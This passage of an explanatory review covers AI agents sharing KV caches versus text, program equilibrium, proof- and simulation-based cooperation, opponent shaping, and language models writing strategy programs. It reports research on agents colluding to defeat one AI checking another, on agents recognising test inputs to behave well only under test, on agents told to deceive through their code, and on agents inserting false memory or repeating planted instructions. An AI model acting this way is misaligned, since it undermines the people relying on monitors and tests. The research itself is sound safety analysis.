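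Scores for individual layers did fall wherever a cache was attacked, but the researchers showed this by comparing each altered cache with its original, which a receiver wouldn't have. An ordinary authentication code is therefore the better check for changes in transit.

If the watermark's key also depends on the user's question, the checker can detect an old cache reused for a new question, and only one of 500 such caches passed. The checker can also tell when an agent in the middle of a chain has discarded the memory it received, because the earlier agents' watermarks will be missing. Beheshti and Xu acknowledge that an agent could still keep that memory, add false content and watermark it correctly. Neither their method nor the authentication code can show that a cache is truthful or safe to act on.

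### Text as the alternative

When agents exchange text, the receiving agent processes the message itself, so its own training against planted instructions can take effect. People and filters can inspect the message, and the sender reveals only what it writes. Despite these substantial advantages, text isn't safe, because an agent may write down a secret or repeat a planted instruction. Baser and colleagues compared shared caches with a main agent that read everything itself, not with one that received a written summary, so their figures don't measure how much safer a summary would be.

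Agents that exchange text instead of caches can also be slower and less accurate. In one test by Asif and colleagues, agents that shared raw caches ran 4.1 times as fast as agents that used text, and those with LCGuard ran 3.6 times as fast. On the larger of Brito and Baquero's two benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 45.0% of questions correctly with caches and 24.4% with text.

A system could use both, and *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes a way to choose between them. The experiments suggest that sharing caches is easiest to justify when one operator runs every agent on the same model with the same safety training and can authenticate each transfer. A hardened agent that has to act on untrusted web pages should read them itself, even though this repeats some work.

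Most agents already communicate through text, as coding assistants do with their subagents. Commercial systems move KV caches between servers and storage, but normally for reuse by the model that produced them. Translating caches between different models is only beginning to be used outside research. Baser and colleagues cite a company that described such a hosted service in November 2026. Their experiments used open models with 3 to 32 billion weights, and neither they nor Brito and Baquero tested a production service.

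## Agents that read each other's programs or learning rules

An agent can share its decision rule as well as its memory by letting another agent read its program. The classifier game was zero-sum, so the defender could never gain by revealing its choice. But when two agents can both gain from cooperating, each may do better if the other can read its decision rule. It may also do worse, because an opponent that knows the rule can exploit it.

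### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c = 1 and raises the other player's by b = 3. The table lists your payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| You defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting raises your payoff by 1. Two players who care only about their own payoffs therefore both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

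In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), players submit computer programs instead of choosing moves directly, and each program can read the other's text before it picks a move. In a program equilibrium, neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program. One example is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, each gets a payoff of 2. If only one does, the other player faces defection and gets at most 0. This arrangement would fail if the programs were secret, because neither could check whether the other was a copy.

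The equilibrium is fragile, however. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (AXRP, 2026), the game theorist points out that one extra space in a program breaks the equilibrium. So does rewording the rule as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", even though the meaning is the same. Programs written independently would almost never match.

Programs that compare source code more loosely are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs checked whether the opponent's code contained particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

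Tennenholtz also proved that readable programs can support any payoffs that the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least what the others could hold them down to, which is 0 here. This means the programs can sustain cooperation even when it divides the gains unfairly. Suppose you always cooperate and I cooperate 40% of the time. I get 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 and you get 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. If my program plays this way only when yours accepts the deal, and otherwise defects, accepting is your best reply.

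### Cooperation by proof

A program could instead examine what its opponent will do, whatever the code looks like. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with one that defects.

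It is less obvious what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require a proof about a proof about a proof, without end. In fact they cooperate. Let C be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and let □C mean "C has a proof". FairBot's code guarantees that

□C → C,

since FairBot finds the proof if there is one, and then cooperates. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that a proof system that can prove □C → C can also prove C. The argument goes like this:

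1. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that amounts to "if Ψ has a proof, then C".
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove "Ψ has a proof". Combined with Ψ itself, this gives a proof of C.
3. FairBot's code makes C true whenever C has a proof. So if Ψ has a proof, then C.
4. That is exactly what Ψ states, so the system has now proved Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, C has one too, by step 2. FairBot finds it and cooperates.

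Nothing similar makes two FairBots defect, because FairBot never searches for a proof of defection.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Andrew Critch, 2016) extends Löb's theorem to programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. If the limit is high enough, two such FairBots still cooperate. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell report that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics what the two programs would do, and about 95% predicted defection.

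Two FairBots can cooperate even if their designers wrote them in different programming languages. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

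Finding the proofs is the main practical obstacle. Searching through every possible text takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, though Critch and colleagues note that a program could try likely proofs first. If the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what it will do.

### Cooperation by simulation

An agent can also run its opponent's program to see what it does. But if both agents do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last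 move.

Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p when it faces this program. The program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, so the opponent earns on average

b(ε + (1 − ε)p) − cp = bε + p(b(1 − ε) − c).

This rises with p as long as b(1 − ε) is greater than c. Full cooperation is therefore a best reply when

ε ≤ 1 − c/b = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

With ε = 0.1, an opponent earns 0.3 by always defecting and 2 by always cooperating. With ε = 0.8, the program cooperates so often that a defector earns 2.4, more than it would earn by cooperating.

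When two copies meet, each simulation has probability ε of being the last, so the chain ends after 1/ε runs on average, or ten if ε is 0.1. The final run cooperates, and every program above it copies that move. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* shows that the program takes only a few lines of Python. It can be slow when ε is small.

With three players, the delay can become unlimited. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that each program simulates two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, and the tenth generation would contain about 357 simulations. The conference version (Cooper et al., 2025) generalised Oesterheld's program. If all the programs can consult the same random numbers, the new programs can support the full range of outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem. Without shared random numbers, simulation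 can't support all of them, but it supports many more than Oesterheld's original program.

Players who choose different methods can still cooperate. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proved that four programs all cooperate with each other: his own, FairBot, PrudentBot, and one that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". The result requires an ε of at most 2/3 and a version of PrudentBot that tolerates a little unconditional cooperation. The program that cooperates only with exact copies is incompatible with all four.

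### Lenient programs that defect

FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues examined a lenient program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two lenient programs both defect, despite the more generous rule, if the limit on the proof search is high enough. The reason is again Löb's theorem, with C now standing for "the lenient program defects against itself". A proof of C would make both programs defect, so by the theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

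If the limit is too low to find that proof, the same two programs cooperate, so in this pairing a better understanding of the opponent ends cooperation. Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen between organisations that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other. They suggest that an organisation adopt a rule like FairBot's before it reveals how it works.

Earlier work left open what happens when FairBot meets the lenient program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled this for a proof system that treats the two moves symmetrically. In such a system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot into the lenient program, so the two must make opposite moves when they meet. Since FairBot never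 cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and the lenient program cooperates.

| Pairing | Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | Both cooperate | 2, 2 |
| Lenient program and lenient program | Both defect | 0, 0 |
| FairBot and lenient program | FairBot defects, the other cooperates | 3, −1 |
| FairBot and a program that always defects | Both defect | 0, 0 |
| Lenient program and a program that always cooperates | Both cooperate | 2, 2 |

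One of these programs defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch and colleagues mistakenly gave its cooperation with an unconditional cooperator as an easy example. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against everyone if it searches long enough for a proof. The quoted statement is automatically true if the program defects. A proof of the statement would therefore make the program defect and the statement true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. A designer could publish this program in good faith, believing it to be a cautious cooperator.

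### A visible rule that invites exploitation

The game of chicken shows a different danger. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10.

Suppose one designer submits a program that reads its opponent and makes whatever move gives the highest payoff in reply. The other designer can exploit this by submitting a program that always drives straight, without reading its opponent. The first program then swerves, because swerving yields −1 and driving straight would yield −10. The second program gains the advantage because the first reads it and responds predictably. If the first program could not read its opponent, the commitment to drive straight would not influence it.

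More transparency doesn't remove this outcome. Duclaux and colleagues proved that any Nash equilibrium in which the players make definite moves remains a program equilibrium, however much access the programs have to each other. In chicken, one driver going straight while the other swerves is such an equilibrium, and if both designers try the stubborn program, they crash. Mutual defection is also such an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, so access to programs adds better outcomes without ruling out the bad one.

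A designer can make bullying unprofitable by giving up some flexibility. Suppose a program swerves against peaceful opponents but, against one that always drives straight, also goes straight with probability r. The stubborn program then earns

(1 − r) × 1 + r × (−10) = 1 − 11r,

which is below zero if r is greater than 1/11. With r = 0.1 it earns −0.1, so its designer would have done better to submit a program that swerves. But carrying out the threat is expensive, since it leaves the threatening program with −1.9 instead of −1. The threat is also useless against a designer who has already submitted a stubborn program without knowing about it. So the program has to be visible early, to the person choosing the opponent's rule, and not only to the opponent during the game.

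### Partial visibility

Most agents can't read each other's programs but still know something about each other. Halpern and Pass call players "translucent" if others may detect a change in their plans and react. Critch and colleagues describe translucency as closer to how human institutions interact and as an extra opportunity for cooperation, although the results assume that everyone knows everyone else is rational.

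In the prisoner's dilemma, players can have reason to cooperate even if they detect each other's intentions only some of the time. Suppose both players intend to cooperate, and you consider defecting. The other player notices with probability α and defects too. Your average payoff from defecting is then 3(1 − α), compared with 2 from cooperating, so cooperating is better if α is greater than 1/3. Essentially the same condition applies to Oesterheld's program, which responds to its opponent's actual move with probability 1 − ε. In both cases, the probability of a response must be at least c/b, the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the other player.

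Duclaux and colleagues tested partial visibility with eight programs, including FairBot and the lenient program. Each program received probabilities for which of the eight it was facing, instead of its opponent's code. It cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it would normally cooperate with exceeded a threshold, which the researchers call its caution. They varied how much the probabilities reduced uncertainty about the opponent's identity, from 0 to 100% in steps of one percentage point. They then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common.

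Cooperation appeared suddenly as the signals removed more uncertainty. In tests where the signals reflected how similarly programs behaved, with caution at 0.8, every equilibrium led to mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold for cooperation was 14% for these signals and 7% for signals based on similarity of code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

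These thresholds come from eight very simple programs, so they are little help in estimating where a threshold would lie for real agents. They also depend on an assumption about whether certain proofs are short enough to find, which is an open problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues present their result as a warning. Some safety methods use one AI agent to check another, and the person relying on the check loses if the two cooperate, which the researchers call collusion. Hiding the agents from each other could be a useful defence for that person, even though it would also prevent the agents from cooperating in a harmless task.

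Visibility also has to reveal something that the agent can't easily fake. Suppose each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, if the players don't choose their programs at random, the possible outcomes are then the same as in the original game. Testing an agent from outside may have this problem, because an agent that can recognise the test inputs can cooperate on those and defect on all others.

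### Learning agents that see each other's parameters

The programs discussed so far were fixed before the game, but agents that learn change their parameters as they play. An agent that can see another's parameters and learning rule can predict how the other will change. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster et al., 2018) uses this prediction in a method called LOLA.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises V₁, treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take a learning step

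Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂,

and tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead. This adds a term to the agent's own gradient:

η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first factor after η measures how much a change in the other agent would benefit this one. The second measures how this agent's parameters affect the direction in which the other learns.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma the second factor is zero, because defecting saves you 1 whatever I do. LOLA can only help if one agent's moves can depend on the other's. Suppose agent B cooperates with probability y. Agent A sees B's move and returns the favour with probability x, but never cooperates if B defected. With the same costs and benefits as before,

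V_A = y(3 − x) and V_B = y(3x − 1).

If A is an ordinary learner, it lowers x to save the cost of cooperating. Once x falls below 1/3, B learns to stop cooperating, and both end up with nothing. If A uses LOLA, its gradient is

−y + η · (3 − x) · 3.

With x = 0.5, y = 0.2 and η = 0.1, this is −0.2 + 0.75 = 0.55. A therefore becomes more generous, and B learns to cooperate more often.

The same formula later leads A to exploit B. Once B always cooperates, y is 1 and the gradient at x = 0.5 is −1 + 0.75 = −0.25, so A becomes less generous again. B keeps cooperating as long as x stays above 1/3. If A settles at 0.4, A gets 2.6 and B gets 0.2, the same unequal outcome that readable programs could support.

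In Foerster and colleagues' experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learned to play tit for tat and cooperated, while two ordinary learners did not. A LOLA agent also earned more against an ordinary learner than another ordinary learner would have. Hiding an agent's parameters gives incomplete protection, because the researchers also built a version of LOLA that estimates them from the agent's moves.

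In chicken, shaping the other agent's learning encourages aggression. If x and y are the probabilities that the two drivers go straight, then V₁ = x − y − 10xy and the extra term is η · 10 · (1 + 10x). This term is always positive, so it pushes the agent towards going straight. Two ordinary learners are in balance when each goes straight 10% of the time and gets −0.1. With η = 0.01, two equally matched LOLA agents balance at about 12.2%, where each gets about −0.15. A LOLA agent facing an ordinary learner also starts to go straight more often, and the learner learns to swerve in response.

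*Learning in Two-Player Games Between Transparent Opponents* (Hutter, 2020) combined this kind of learning with agents that could predict each other's moves. The agents reliably learned to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, each tried to push the other into giving way, and both sometimes ended up with the worst outcome. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites this work as showing that transparent learners don't reach cooperative equilibria, but that fits only the chicken results.

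Stable opponent shaping (Letcher et al., 2019) limits LOLA's extra term when it would prevent the agents from converging. Model-free opponent shaping (Lu et al., 2022) needs no gradients from the other agent. It treats the opponent's whole learning process as one long game and learns by trial and error how to steer it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned to extort ordinary learners, but two agents using the method cooperated. An opponent can therefore exploit an agent with a predictable learning rule without seeing its parameters.

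### Language models that write and read programs

A neural network's weights are hard to read as a strategy, but a language model can write its strategy as an ordinary program and show it to its opponent. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner began by testing whether language models can understand such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They also hid the class names, and then scrambled every name in the code, to check that the models weren't relying on helpful names.

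| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, told to reason step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), told to reason step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The better models hardly needed the names, so they would be harder to fool with friendly words than the programs in Oesterheld's tournament story. But even the best model misjudged about one program in eight, and models did worse on programs that made random choices. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. However, an opponent that writes its code to deceive could cause more errors than the strategies in this library, which were not written for that purpose.

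In the second experiment, agents running on the open model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each match had ten stages. In each stage, both agents wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds. The programs could read each other's code while playing, and before writing its next program, each agent could read its opponent's previous one and the results. The researchers ran each pairing ten times in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and ten times in the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other player's colour.

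All three types of agent were told to maximise their own payoff. Cooperative agents were also told to avoid deception and exploitation, and deceptive agents were told to deceive when it helped, including through how they presented their code. All three types generally earned most when paired with cooperative agents. The other two types exploited cooperative agents moderately, but deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. GPT-4o classified the programs and found that only deceptive agents regularly wrote programs designed mainly to mislead.

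Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate which types would spread in a large population. In the Coin Game, the pure payoff maximisers always took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

It is hard to tell how much transparency contributed to these results, because the experiment had no comparison group with hidden programs. The programs used their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents moved towards simple versions of tit for tat, which only have to remember the opponent's moves, and repetition can support cooperation even when nobody reads code. A design like RevengeBench's, which varies whether a challenger sees the opponent's real code, could separate the effects of transparency and repetition. The agents did keep reacting to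 each other between stages. GPT-4o judged that only 9.9% of the later programs had no link to the opponent's previous one.

Language models can also help prove what such programs will do. In about two months, agents running on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics behind the results of Duclaux and colleagues. The proofs settle 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, and the other nine depend on the open problem about proof length. But all twelve programs are only a few lines long, and neither this work nor the experiment with Kimi K2 shows how to prove what a language model itself will do.
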